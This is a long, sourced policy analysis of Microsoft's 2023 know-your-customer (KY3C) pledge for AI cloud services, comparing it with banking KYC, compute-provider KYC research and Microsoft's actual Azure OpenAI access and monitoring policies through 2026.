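# Microsoft's July 2023 know-your-customer pledge for AI cloud services (KY3C)

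## What Microsoft promised in July 2023

KY3C is Microsoft's name for a set of duties that would adapt the banking principle of "know your customer" to artificial intelligence. The three Cs are the cloud, the customer and the content. Developers of powerful AI models would have to know the cloud, meaning the data centres on which their models run. Companies that sell AI services would have to know their customers, at least in some sensitive cases, and the public would get a label or other mark on AI-generated content. In May 2023 Microsoft, which runs the cloud computing business Azure, proposed that governments write these duties into law. In July 2023 it included the idea in a list of its own voluntary commitments, published as it endorsed those the White House had agreed with seven AI companies.

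In its July 2023 pledge, Microsoft wrote that it would "support the development of" the know-your-customer concept. Whether that commits Microsoft to running identity checks on its own AI customers depends on how one reads the phrase.

### Know your customer in banking

American banks' duty to know their customers (KYC) rests on the Bank Secrecy Act, a body of law that began in 1970. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the act, named four core elements of the duty in *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016). A bank identifies each customer and verifies their identity. If the customer is a company, the bank does the same for the people who own or control it. The bank also works out the purpose of the relationship so that it can draw up a risk profile. It then monitors the account, reports suspicious transactions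 and updates its information when something relevant changes.

FinCEN describes the risk profile as information gathered when a customer opens an account, which the bank uses as a baseline for judging later activity. The bank does not have to give customers a score. If a customer starts wiring money across borders for no apparent reason, the bank has to review the customer again because the activity doesn't match the baseline.

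The check on owners was the new part of the 2016 rule. Until then, banks had no general duty to find out who owned or controlled a company, and criminals used shell companies to hold accounts anonymously. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) explains how the check works. The bank collects the name, date of birth, address and social security or other government identity number of everyone who owns a quarter or more of the company, and of one senior person who runs it, so between one and five people in all. It can check these details against a passport, a driving licence or other sources. It may accept the company's account of who its owners are unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on it. Since February 2026, banks have not had to repeat the check every time the same company opens another account.

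Microsoft's summary of KYC, which it used in both May and July 2023, covers verifying identities, establishing risk profiles and monitoring transactions. It does not mention identifying a customer's owners, although a shell company can presumably rent computing power about as easily as it can open a bank account.

### The layers of an AI service

A bank normally deals directly with its account holder, but there may be several companies between an AI model and the person who uses it. Microsoft introduced KY3C in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023) ("the Blueprint"), which begins its proposals for regulation from this fact. At the bottom is the data centre, with its specialised chips and fast network connections. Developers train a model there, then run it for users in the same data centre or another one. At the top is the application, the program that people see. An application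 usually reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another, so the business behind the application need not run the model itself.

In 2023 Microsoft worked at every level. It had built a supercomputer in Iowa solely for OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, with more than 285,000 processor cores and more than 10,000 graphics processors. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's infrastructure there, and Azure ran the finished model. Microsoft also sold other businesses API access to GPT-4 through its Azure OpenAI Service and built its own applications on such models, including Bing Chat and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.

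"Customer" is harder to define for AI services than for a bank. A Bing Chat user dealt with Microsoft. A firm that bought access to GPT-4 through Azure was also Microsoft's customer, but the people who used that firm's application were the firm's customers and might have had no dealings with Microsoft. A ChatGPT user dealt with OpenAI, although the model ran on Microsoft's machines. Any know-your-customer scheme has to specify which company must know the customer, and Microsoft's general answer was the company with the direct relationship.

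### From the Blueprint to the July document

Microsoft published the Blueprint on 25 May 2023, with a foreword by Brad Smith, its vice chair and president. The paper was partly a response to a White House call for commitments from AI companies, so it mixes proposals for governments with promises by Microsoft. Microsoft set many of its promises in boxes headed "Microsoft commitments", including an annual transparency report and help for governments in deciding which models should need a licence. None of the boxes includes a promise to know one's customers. KY3C is among the proposals for new law. Microsoft wrote that it "would make sense" to apply the banking principle to AI, tied it to a licensing system for the most advanced models, and called the approach "worth considering".

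The White House commitments followed on 21 July, when President Biden convened seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies would test models for dangerous abilities before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and reward outsiders who found flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, research social risks, and work on useful applications. The commitments were to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

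None of the eight commitments includes finding out who a company's customers are. The passage on marking AI content allows companies to leave out any information that would identify the user. But the White House text left companies free to make additional commitments, and Microsoft did. In its 21 July announcement, *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*, Microsoft endorsed all eight and said it was "independently committing to several others". The know-your-customer pledge is one of those additions, so Microsoft alone made it.

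The pledge is item 9 of the 14 numbered commitments in a longer paper, *Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation* ("the July document"; Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft promised that it "will support the development of an expanded 'know-your-customer' concept for AI services", modelled on what already existed for high-risk financial services. The document's first page is dated 19 July, but Microsoft's later citations of it use a file name dated 21 July.

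That sentence was new. Almost everything beneath it came from Smith's foreword to the Blueprint, with the same definition of KYC, the same three duties in the same order and the same closing remarks about deception and democracy. Apart from a few small changes of phrasing, Microsoft made three edits:

- It cut the sentence on the origins of KYC in the fight against money laundering and terrorist finance.
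- It inserted the word "must", so that developers of powerful models "must first" know the cloud on which they build and run them.
- It added a last sentence, in which Microsoft undertakes to play its part by "taking the following steps" to adopt tools that show where a piece of content came from. No steps follow. (Item 3, on the same tools, does contain some.)

Within eight weeks, Microsoft reused a passage it had written as advice to legislators to explain its own commitment, and kept the statement that new laws would be necessary. It did not rewrite the part on customers to say what Microsoft itself would do. The duty still falls on "the company that has a direct relationship with a customer", whichever company that is, and still applies in cases "such as" sensitive uses, a term the July document never defines.

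### A promise to advocate or a promise to practise

Item 9 can be read as a promise of advocacy, under which Microsoft would help to work out what KYC for AI should be and encourage governments and other companies to adopt it. Microsoft could keep that promise by publishing detailed proposals, supporting legislation or helping a standards body to write procedures, all without checking any customer's identity. It would break the promise by working to prevent any such scheme. Supporting the idea while objecting to much of a particular draft would fall between the two, and Microsoft was roughly in that position when the Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule for cloud providers.

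The pledge can also be read as a promise that Microsoft would carry out checks itself. It would verify who its AI customers were, at least where the use was sensitive, assess the risk and watch for signs of misuse. Publishing white papers would not be enough to fulfil that promise. An outsider would want to see a registration procedure that some applicants fail, or accounts that Microsoft had closed.

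The phrase "will support the development of" in item 9 suggests that Microsoft was promising advocacy. Elsewhere in the July document, Microsoft promised that it "will implement" a federal framework for managing AI risk, "will deploy" tools for tracing content and "will release" a yearly report. It used "will support the development of" for only two other things, a licensing regime for highly capable models and a national registry of high-risk AI systems. Microsoft can't create either by itself, since a licensing regime needs a regulator and the registry, as Microsoft describes it, needs a federal government to maintain it. In its announcement, Microsoft described its commitment on the registry as "advocating for" one, so the same phrase is unlikely to mean something much stronger in item 9. The sentence in item 9 also contrasts finance, where KYC is already "implemented", with AI, where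 it still needs development.

The phrase could also cover work Microsoft does itself, because a company can develop a way of checking customers by trying it on its own, whereas a registry needs a government. Item 9's heading, "Securing the use of Microsoft AI systems for highly capable models", also seems to describe things Microsoft does, although the licensing regime is under it too. On 27 October 2023 Natasha Crampton, one of the leaders of Microsoft's responsible AI work, described the company's July additions as "several other policies and practices", but that is a loose description of a mixed list, and I would not put much weight on it.

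The best evidence that Microsoft meant to practise KY3C, and not only lobby for it, is six weeks older than the pledge. On 8 June 2023, in *Announcing Microsoft's AI Customer Commitments*, Microsoft (2023) told its business customers, "We want to work with you to apply KY3C". This work was to be part of a new AI Assurance Program to help customers with legal and regulatory requirements. Microsoft listed "regulatory advocacy" as a separate element of the program, so by "apply" it evidently meant more than lobbying. The offer could mean that Microsoft would check its business customers, or that it would help those businesses check their own customers. It appears under a heading about support in dealing with regulators, after a passage on how Microsoft had helped banks use the cloud within their rules. "We want to" is also an invitation, and Microsoft used a more cautious verb in its formal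 commitment in July.

In item 6 of the July document, which covers cybersecurity, Microsoft promised to invest in "preventing, detecting, and disrupting abusive and malicious use" of its AI infrastructure, technologies and products. It would use a mix of process, technical and legal controls and review how well they worked. This promise concerns customers' conduct and resembles the part of KYC in which a bank monitors transactions, but it does not cover other parts, such as identifying customers. A provider can notice that an account keeps requesting malicious code, and shut the account down, without learning who opened it. Microsoft also treated cybersecurity and KYC separately in the document. Item 6 includes what Microsoft calls a comprehensive list of its AI cybersecurity commitments, which repeats seven from elsewhere in the document, including the licensing regime and the registry,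 but omits item 9.

On balance, the advocacy reading fits the text better. Item 6 is a firmer basis for holding Microsoft to watching for misuse. The only support for a promise to verify identities is the June offer and an uncertain inference from item 9.

Under either reading the pledge is hard to test, because Microsoft set no deadline, no measure of success and no requirement to report progress. Some of its other commitments were more specific. Microsoft undertook to update the White House at the end of 2023 on its work towards safety standards, and it expected to finish the engineering for marking AI-generated images by the same date. Its promise of a yearly transparency report is easier still to check, because anyone can see whether the report has been published. Microsoft described the first one as "delivering on that commitment".

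## How the three checks would work

Microsoft worked out "know your cloud" in more detail than the rest of KY3C. Under this check, the developer of a powerful model would have to train and run it in a data centre licensed by the government. No such licence existed in 2023, but Microsoft proposed one in the Blueprint and again in item 8 of the July document, just before the know-your-customer pledge in item 9.

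### Licensed models in licensed data centres

A new regulator would license both the developers of the most powerful models and the operators of the data centres they used. It would first decide which models needed a licence. Microsoft wanted to cover only the small number at the frontier, which could be identified either by the computing power used to train them or by what they could do. It thought a test of ability would last longer but be harder to write, so it suggested starting with computing power and replacing it "in short order".

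A developer above the line would notify the regulator before a large training run and assess the model for dangerous abilities. Experts from inside and outside the company would test the model at several points before release, and the developer would go on monitoring it afterwards. To get its own licence, a data-centre operator would have to show that it met standards of cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and possibly that it complied with export controls. It would then have four continuing duties:

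- to protect the models from theft and attack, exchanging information about threats with the developer and the regulator;
- to know, in some cases, the customers who use the models;
- to help enforce export controls as these developed;
- to keep the ability to step in and stop an AI system that runs critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid.

Microsoft also suggested, as "one possible approach", that operators could report any heavy use of computing power that looked like a large training run. The regulator could compare those reports with developers' notices to look for undeclared runs. Microsoft did not say whether operators should turn away unlicensed customers or only report them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) contains a stricter version, in which cloud providers would have to refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone they had not verified.

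Under Microsoft's plan, a developer could also build and run its own data centre if it met the same standards, but it would then be checking itself. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem when a developer and a cloud company are close partners, and give OpenAI and Microsoft itself as an example. Both partners gain from fast progress, so they have a reason to agree on false reports. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections, whistleblower schemes and rules to keep the two sides independent.

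### Who checks the customer

Under item 9, the company with the direct customer relationship is responsible for checking the customer, at least for the undefined "sensitive uses". Microsoft had reviewed its own "sensitive" AI projects through an internal programme since 2019 and may have had similar cases in mind.

Suppose a small software firm builds an assistant for chemists on GPT-4, which it reaches through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and sells the assistant to a commercial laboratory. When a chemist there types in a question, the assistant sends it to the model on Microsoft's servers and returns the answer. Microsoft has a contract with the software firm, the software firm has one with the laboratory, and the laboratory employs the chemist. OpenAI, which made the model, may deal only with Microsoft.

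Under item 9, Microsoft would have to know the software firm, and the software firm would have to know the laboratory, but neither would have to know the chemist. If the chemist asked how to make a nerve agent, Microsoft could trace the request to the software firm's account. To trace it further, Microsoft would need the firm's records and then the laboratory's. The firm might have three employees and keep no useful records.

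Companies that host models can already do the first part of this. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes platforms verifying the identity behind each API account and keeping logs that link requests to it, which falls short of full KYC as regulators understand it. OpenAI, for example, keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for only 30 days by default.

In item 8, Microsoft assigns the customer check to a different party, "the cloud operator on which the model is operating". In the chemist's case, Microsoft is both the cloud operator and the software firm's supplier, so it has to know the firm under either item. But if the laboratory counts as one of the customers "accessing the model", item 8 would require Microsoft to know the laboratory, although under item 9 that is the software firm's job.

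The conflict is clearer if the software firm buys access to GPT-4 from OpenAI instead. OpenAI then has the direct relationship with the firm and must do the check under item 9. But the model still runs on Azure, as it did in 2023, so under item 8 Microsoft must do the check, even though it has never dealt with the firm.

Both versions come from the Blueprint, the direct relationship from Smith's foreword and the cloud operator from the chapter on licensing. Microsoft acknowledged in item 8 that "more thought and discussion" would be needed on who should collect and keep customer data in different situations. Although Microsoft did not propose this, the company with the direct relationship could do the check and the cloud operator could rely on its records, much as a bank may accept a company's own account of who its owners are. Until someone settles the question, each company in the chain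 can reasonably assume that another is responsible.

### Labels on content

For "know your content", Microsoft wanted the law to require labels only "in important scenarios", with video and audio as its main examples. The law would also require labels on some kinds of original material altered with AI. Microsoft did not say whether the model's developer or the application's owner would have to apply the labels.

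Viewers would learn from such a label that AI had made a clip, but not who had asked for it. Labelling therefore works the same way whether or not anyone has identified the customer. It would do nothing about the chemist, who already knows that the answer came from an AI model. Labelling is a measure against deception and, apart from the name, has little in common with KYC.

### KYC for companies that rent out computing power

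The most detailed research on KYC for AI is about cloud operators. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) took up Microsoft's idea five months after the Blueprint and worked out what a US rule might require. The scheme covers companies that rent out computing power for training AI models. It excludes the use of finished models, and Heim and colleagues likewise exclude services that offer ready-made models. This work is therefore a good test of item 8, but it barely covers the software firm and its chemist.

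Egan and Heim would apply the check only to customers who use more than a set amount of computing power. A provider can work out the amount from its bills, because it charges by the hour for each chip:

total operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × time × share of top speed achieved

The provider would keep a running total for each customer, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Before the customer crossed it, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, the directors' names, and the owners' birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. It would ask what the computing power was for and, where relevant, who the customer was renting it to. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government, and cut off any customer who reached the threshold without completing the check.

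Egan and Heim suggested setting the initial threshold at the amount of computing power used to train models such as GPT-4, whose training they estimated cost about $50 million. Very few customers spend that much. They expected most customers to be far below the threshold or well above it, so few would be checked by accident.

One objection is that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to what it can do. Developers find ways to train equally good models with less of it, and Egan and Heim accept that some small specialised models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points to a newer example, OpenAI's o1, which far outperformed GPT-4o on hard science and mathematics questions after extra training in reasoning. That training probably took less than a tenth of the computing power of GPT-4o's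 original training, and using the same amount for more of the original kind of training would have brought a negligible gain. A customer could also add reasoning training to a model that anyone can download, and the cloud provider would then count only the computing power used for the added training.

Egan and Heim respond that the government should review the threshold regularly. Heim and colleagues would add other warning signs, such as training on biological data. Microsoft preferred to test models for abilities, but this would not help a cloud operator much, because the operator has to decide whom to check before there is a model to test. At that stage, it can still count chips. A threshold based on computing power is therefore probably unavoidable for this purpose, even though it will miss some dangerous models.

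**What a provider can see.** Cloud companies promise not to read their customers' code and data, and some sell services designed to make reading them technically impossible. Heim and colleagues describe what the companies can still see, drawing partly on interviews with six commercial providers.

| Information | Does the provider collect it already? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, billing addresses, payment and IP details | Yes | Often |
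| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, to keep the system running | Yes, but probably at a cost in performance |
| How hard each chip and its memory are working | Some providers do | Yes, but probably at a cost in performance |
| Code, training data, settings | No | The provider normally cannot look |

A provider can use the information in the middle rows to estimate the size of a job and probably tell whether the customer is training a model or running one. Heim and colleagues cite software that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using records from an MIT computing cluster. They doubt that it would do as well in a commercial data centre, because researchers had run most of the test jobs. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

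Later work suggests that large training runs are hard to hide. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that measures only a data centre's electricity use. When the operator didn't try to hide training, their method caught at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. They then tried eight ways of hiding training, and only making the amount of work vary widely from step to step succeeded. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but over a day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, varying the work this way also used 93% to 267% more computing power for the same result.

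Kimpson and colleagues assumed an inspector who does not trust the operator. A cloud company watching its own customers has much more information than a power meter gives. But Kimpson and colleagues were distinguishing training from the ordinary running of AI models, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that power readings alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

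None of these methods shows what a model is for. A provider might establish that a customer was training a very large model, but still have only the customer's word about its purpose. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will help by having the chip certify a specific fact about a job, such as which data went into it, without revealing anything else. They note that nobody has yet fully proved this in commercial use.

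An AI developer could stay below the threshold at each cloud company by spreading a training run over several. Criminals do something similar with cash, breaking large sums into smaller ones because American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a practice called structuring. Splitting a run within a single cloud company is fairly easy to spot, since the company can see all its own machines.

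Heim and colleagues reply that splitting the work between companies would be impractical. Each new generation of models needs roughly ten times the computing power of the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, the developer of the next generation would need more than ten providers, and few companies have enough chips. This is a good answer for a developer at ten times the threshold, but a weak one for a developer at one and a half times, because two providers would be enough.

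Splitting has also become easier since they wrote. Machines training a model together used to need constant, fast communication, which kept them in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), which Egan co-wrote, describes INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The paper concludes that splitting is now much more feasible, but leaves open how many developers will try it.

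Seferis and Fist are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They derive a detection method from what cloud providers can realistically observe, and find that it works against a range of evasion strategies. But the method relies on each provider recognising training on its own machines. It fails if customers can disguise training as something else, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026).

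Providers would also have to share information about their customers, which American competition law may limit, although the authorities said in 2014 that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance and a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Microsoft had promised in item 7 of the July document to join an exchange of information about serious threats to highly capable models, but it did not mention customer records.

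Matching lists fails if a customer uses different company names, so it depends on finding out who owns each company. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate such checks by chip sellers as moderately effective, but warn that screening software with incomplete data can miss a buyer hidden behind a complex corporate structure. A customer may also use a cloud provider abroad. Heim and colleagues would therefore make a country's access to advanced chips depend on its joining the scheme, though they admit this could hurt the American chip industry.

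**Privacy.** *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that KYC for cloud providers conflicts with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues' main reply is that their scheme would affect only a small number of large companies, and that privacy law protects people much more than companies. This greatly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the companies' owners and directors are people, and Egan and Heim's proposal includes collecting their home addresses. Heim and colleagues also suggest that a provider might report on a customer from an allied country to that country's government instead of to Washington.

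A threshold based on computing power would not work for hosted applications, because asking a model how to make a nerve agent takes almost none. The threshold would not separate the chemist who asks this from millions of harmless users. A rule for sensitive uses would have to identify people by what they ask or by the kind of application they use, and either way it would reach individuals and small firms. Microsoft's pledge also covers these cases, for which the research on computing providers is least useful.

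## What checks Microsoft applies to its own AI customers

In July 2024, a year after the pledge, Azure OpenAI was a "Limited Access" service, meaning Microsoft chose who could use it. Under the policy then in force, *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, Microsoft admitted only "approved enterprise customers and partners". The software firm with the chemistry assistant would have needed this approval to use GPT-4 through Azure, and the chemist could not have signed up as a private individual.

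### Registration and vetting

The firm had to fill in a registration form, which showed the available uses for the models it selected. It had to attest to every use it planned and could not use the service for anything else. To add a use later, it had to submit another form. Microsoft could ask the firm to verify its information again, and had "sole discretion" over whether to admit the firm, based on eligibility criteria and a vetting process.

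This is the closest Microsoft has come to applying bank-style KYC to its AI customers. It could compare customers' later activity with the uses they declared, as a bank does with a customer's risk profile.

Microsoft's policy does not describe the vetting, so it is hard to know how thorough it was. Staff may have looked the firm up in a company register or only read the form. The policy does not require anyone to identify the firm's owners or customers, so Microsoft could have followed it without hearing of the laboratory.

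### Rules of conduct, filters and monitoring

Once admitted, the firm had to follow Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*. As of November 2024, the code barred any use the customer had not declared, as well as companionship chatbots, social scoring that led to unfair treatment, and facial recognition by American police. Where an application might affect someone's job, finances or legal position, a human had to oversee its decisions.

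The code's list of forbidden content included malware and aid to terrorist organisations. The code did not mention chemical weapons separately, but a general ban on activities that significantly harm people would cover a request for a nerve agent.

Microsoft also required its customers to monitor their own users, with measures "to detect fraudulent user behavior in account creation and during use". This fits item 9 of the July document. But the duty applied only "as appropriate for the application and circumstances", and detecting fraud requires less than verifying identity, so a customer could probably have complied without learning its users' names.

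Microsoft ran two automatic safeguards. Content filters screened users' prompts and the model's answers for hateful, violent or sexual material and for content about self-harm. In October 2023 Microsoft added a detector for "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's restrictions. Filters have little to do with KYC, because they screen text regardless of who sent it. A politely worded question about nerve agents may not fit any of the four categories, and preventing a harmful answer would then depend largely on the model refusing to give one.

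The second safeguard, abuse monitoring, is more like a bank's monitoring of transactions. In its October 2023 update for the British government, Microsoft described it as detecting "recurring content and/or behaviors" that suggest a breach of the code or other terms. Microsoft stored all prompts and answers for up to 30 days so that it could detect these patterns. The monitoring might therefore have missed a chemist who asked only once.

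In the update, Microsoft described monitoring for breaches of rules that apply to everyone. It did not say whether it also compared each customer's activity with the uses that customer had declared, which could reveal, for example, a chemistry assistant suddenly writing thousands of political messages.

In March 2024, Microsoft also released a tool that lets customers monitor their users, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). The tool ranks users who may be abusing an application and produces a report on them. The software firm could have used it to notice the laboratory's account, but it would have been up to the firm whether to act.

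### Permission to turn the safeguards off

Some customers can get separate approval to have the filters and monitoring loosened or removed. In 2024 Microsoft gave the widest choice of settings only to "managed" customers, who dealt directly with one of its account teams, so the three-person software firm would probably not have qualified. Managed customers had to attest to their uses again to get these settings.

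Only managed customers could get monitoring switched off, after which Microsoft no longer stored their prompts and answers in the usual way. These are presumably the customers Microsoft knows best, since its own staff talk to them. Microsoft treated knowing a customer as a partial substitute for monitoring, whereas KYC requires a bank to keep monitoring the accounts of customers it knows well.

There can be good reasons to turn off monitoring. A hospital may not want a cloud company to keep its questions about patients, and Microsoft may reasonably think a hospital it has worked with for years is unlikely to abuse the service. But customers had to promise to keep to specific uses in return, and without monitoring Microsoft lost the most obvious way to check whether they did.

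### Access opens to all Azure customers

Microsoft has since dropped registration for most customers. It now offers OpenAI's models under the name "Foundry Models sold by Azure", and in the policy as it stood in June 2026, Microsoft states that all Azure customers are eligible unless a service indicates otherwise. They may put the models to any use that its terms and code of conduct allow. A customer has to register in only two cases:

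- it wants a model that Microsoft has designated as Limited Access;
- it wants approval to change the filters, which Microsoft now calls "guardrails", or the abuse monitoring.

The change came between November 2024, when the code of conduct still restricted the service to approved enterprise customers, and June 2026. In November 2025, Microsoft's training page *Describe Azure OpenAI's access and responsible AI policies* still told learners that they had to register once to experiment and again before putting an application into production. The change may have come after that, but it is just as likely that nobody had updated the page.

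The new policy gives no reason for the change. It describes the remaining restrictions as part of Microsoft's "commitment to responsible AI", the same phrase the earlier policy used for much wider restrictions. The earlier policy did say that Microsoft "currently" limited access, so Microsoft may never have intended registration to be permanent.

In 2026 the software firm can build its chemistry assistant on most models without telling Microsoft that the product involves chemistry. Microsoft then presumably knows little more about the firm than the account and billing details that any cloud company holds, and customers can often disguise those details.

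Any customer can adjust how severe content must be to trigger Microsoft's guardrails, but turning them partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval. Only managed customers and those in an eligible program can get it. For some advanced models, Microsoft may set stricter conditions for turning off abuse monitoring.

The new policy is closer to the pledge than the old one in one respect, which is that Microsoft now checks only some customers. Item 9 would require companies to know their customers only in cases such as sensitive uses, whereas in 2024 Microsoft registered everyone. But Microsoft now selects customers for checking by the model and settings they request. A firm that uses an ordinary model with ordinary settings to rank job applicants does not have to register, even though most people would call that a sensitive use.

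### How the checks compare with a bank's

| A bank's duty | Azure OpenAI in 2024 | Policy in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer and verify their identity | Registration and vetting, by methods the policy does not describe | For most models, an Azure account is enough |
| Find out who owns a company | No stated requirement | No stated requirement |
| Learn the purpose of the relationship and draw up a risk profile | Customers declared their uses | No declaration for most models |
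| Monitor activity | Automatic abuse monitoring | Automatic abuse monitoring |
| Report suspicious activity to the authorities | No stated requirement | No stated requirement |

Microsoft has kept the monitoring, which works without knowing who the customer is, and has given up asking most customers about purpose.

The checks in the table can't be attributed to the July 2023 pledge. In these policies, Microsoft gives no start date for registration or abuse monitoring and does not link either to the pledge. Both were in place by October 2023. In that month's update, Microsoft pointed to security measures it had taken since July, but it described abuse monitoring as a feature its products already had. The jailbreak detector and the report on abusive users came later, but neither identifies anyone.

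**Reviews of sensitive uses.** Microsoft has one other procedure that involves judging what particular customers will do, its Sensitive Uses program. The program reviews AI projects that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Employees must report such projects, and specialists then set conditions for them. The program dates from 2017, so it didn't result from the pledge either.

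Most of these reviews concern Microsoft's own products, but some concern systems that its staff build for a particular customer. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 450 reviews between July 2025 and June 2026. Nearly 30% of them, or roughly 130, were for these custom systems. About a fifth of these custom-system reviews were in healthcare and life sciences, and a tenth in financial services.

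In these cases, Microsoft knows who the customer is and what the system is for, and can set conditions before anyone uses the system. This is closer to a bank's risk assessment than anything in the standard terms is, but it covers only customers who have Microsoft build something for them. The software firm builds its own product, so the code of conduct applies to it, but Microsoft doesn't have to review the design.

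European law led to some later changes in Microsoft's rules for customers. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including social scoring, from February 2025. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the company updated its contracts, including a newer Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, to make clear to customers that they could not engage in the banned practices. It also wrote guidance to keep its marketing and sales staff from selling general-purpose AI for those purposes, which gives salespeople a reason to ask what a customer wants the product for.

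### Labels on AI-generated images

Microsoft delivered the image labels it had promised, having announced the plan in May 2023, two months before the pledge. It reported in *Progress with our AI commitments* (October 2023) that Bing Image Creator now automatically disclosed that its images were AI-generated. By the end of the year, it was also attaching signed records to images from Microsoft Designer, Microsoft Paint and the DALL-E 3 model in Azure OpenAI. The record shows when the image was made and that it came from a Microsoft product, and anyone can read it with a free online tool. But it is easily lost because it is stored in the image file's metadata, and Microsoft acknowledged in its 2024 report that such records would not be enough without other methods, such as invisible watermarks. Labelling has moved more slowly for video and audio, the main examples Microsoft gave when it proposed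 KY3C. The products named in the 2024 report all make still images, and in 2026 Microsoft was still writing of its "readiness" to mark content across its relevant products.

### The AI Assurance Program

In the autumn of 2023, Microsoft repeated its June offer to apply KY3C with business customers through the AI Assurance Program, saying in an interview in Technology Record's *Issue 30* (2023) that it "will collaborate with customers to apply KY3C". Technology Record named Antony Cook, a Microsoft vice president and deputy general counsel, as the person in charge. The offer was still a future plan, with no example of a customer who had taken it up.

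By May 2024, Microsoft no longer included KY3C in its description of the AI Assurance Program. In its first transparency report, Microsoft wrote that it had created the program to help customers make sure their applications met legal requirements. The program included a promise to attest to how Microsoft was following a federal framework for managing AI risk, and support in dealing with regulators, the heading under which KY3C had appeared in June 2023. The body of the report does not mention KY3C or "know your customer".

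The text of Microsoft's two October 2023 updates doesn't mention item 9, the know-your-customer pledge, either, and the omission means more in the long update than in the short one. The short post lists highlights, all tied to White House commitments, which left little room for a pledge that Microsoft had made alone. In the long update, Microsoft restated its support for licensing the most capable models, which is item 8 of the July document, and confirmed that a transparency report was coming. The British government had also asked specifically how companies prevented misuse of their models, which would have been an obvious place to bring up knowing one's customers, but Microsoft answered with abuse monitoring.

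In the 2026 report, Microsoft discusses customers at length but doesn't name KY3C or the AI Assurance Program. It uses "assurance" mostly to mean evidence that AI systems are trustworthy, such as certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Customers can use this evidence to check Microsoft, whereas KY3C is about checking customers.

The program may have done some KY3C work in private. Advice on regulation is often confidential, and a bank that asked Microsoft for help with its AI controls might not want that made public. But if Microsoft had developed a working version of KY3C, it would have had good reason to describe it, because it was recommending the idea to governments.

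### No figures on refusals or suspensions

Microsoft's 2024 report covers a period when every Azure OpenAI customer had to register, but Microsoft did not disclose how many customers had applied, been refused, or lost their access. How often customers fail a check is the most useful evidence about it. Microsoft did publish other figures in the report, including the number of its transparency notes (33) and the number of stars that programmers had given one of its testing tools on GitHub (1,100).

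According to the 2025 report, every AI incident that Microsoft handled in 2024 involved people deliberately trying to get round its security or misuse its products. This finding does not test registration, because it covers all of Microsoft's AI products, including ones that anybody can use without applying. Vetting cannot stop someone who steals an approved customer's login. The thief's requests arrive under a name that Microsoft has already cleared, so only monitoring is likely to catch them.

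In 2026 Microsoft published more detailed numbers on incidents. Its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025 and opened AI safety or security cases on more than 600 of them. Malicious use and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks were among the most frequent subjects. Microsoft classified 28% of the cases as not being vulnerabilities. But the submissions are reports of problems with Microsoft's systems, many of them from outside researchers, and a report may concern a flaw that no customer exploited. The chapters on how Microsoft releases and monitors its AI products still give no count of customers turned away or cut off, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 2024 vetting stopped anyone.

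## The proposed US rule on identifying cloud customers and Microsoft's response

On 29 January 2024, while Microsoft was still vetting its Azure OpenAI customers, the US government proposed requiring American cloud companies to check their customers' identities. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the proposal. The proposed rule covered infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning processors, storage and networks that customers rent to run software they choose.

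### Two executive orders

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) rests on two presidential orders with different aims. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It addressed foreign hackers who rent American servers, use them to steal data or spy, and move to new servers before investigators can catch up. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record their customers' identities. Trump told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers.

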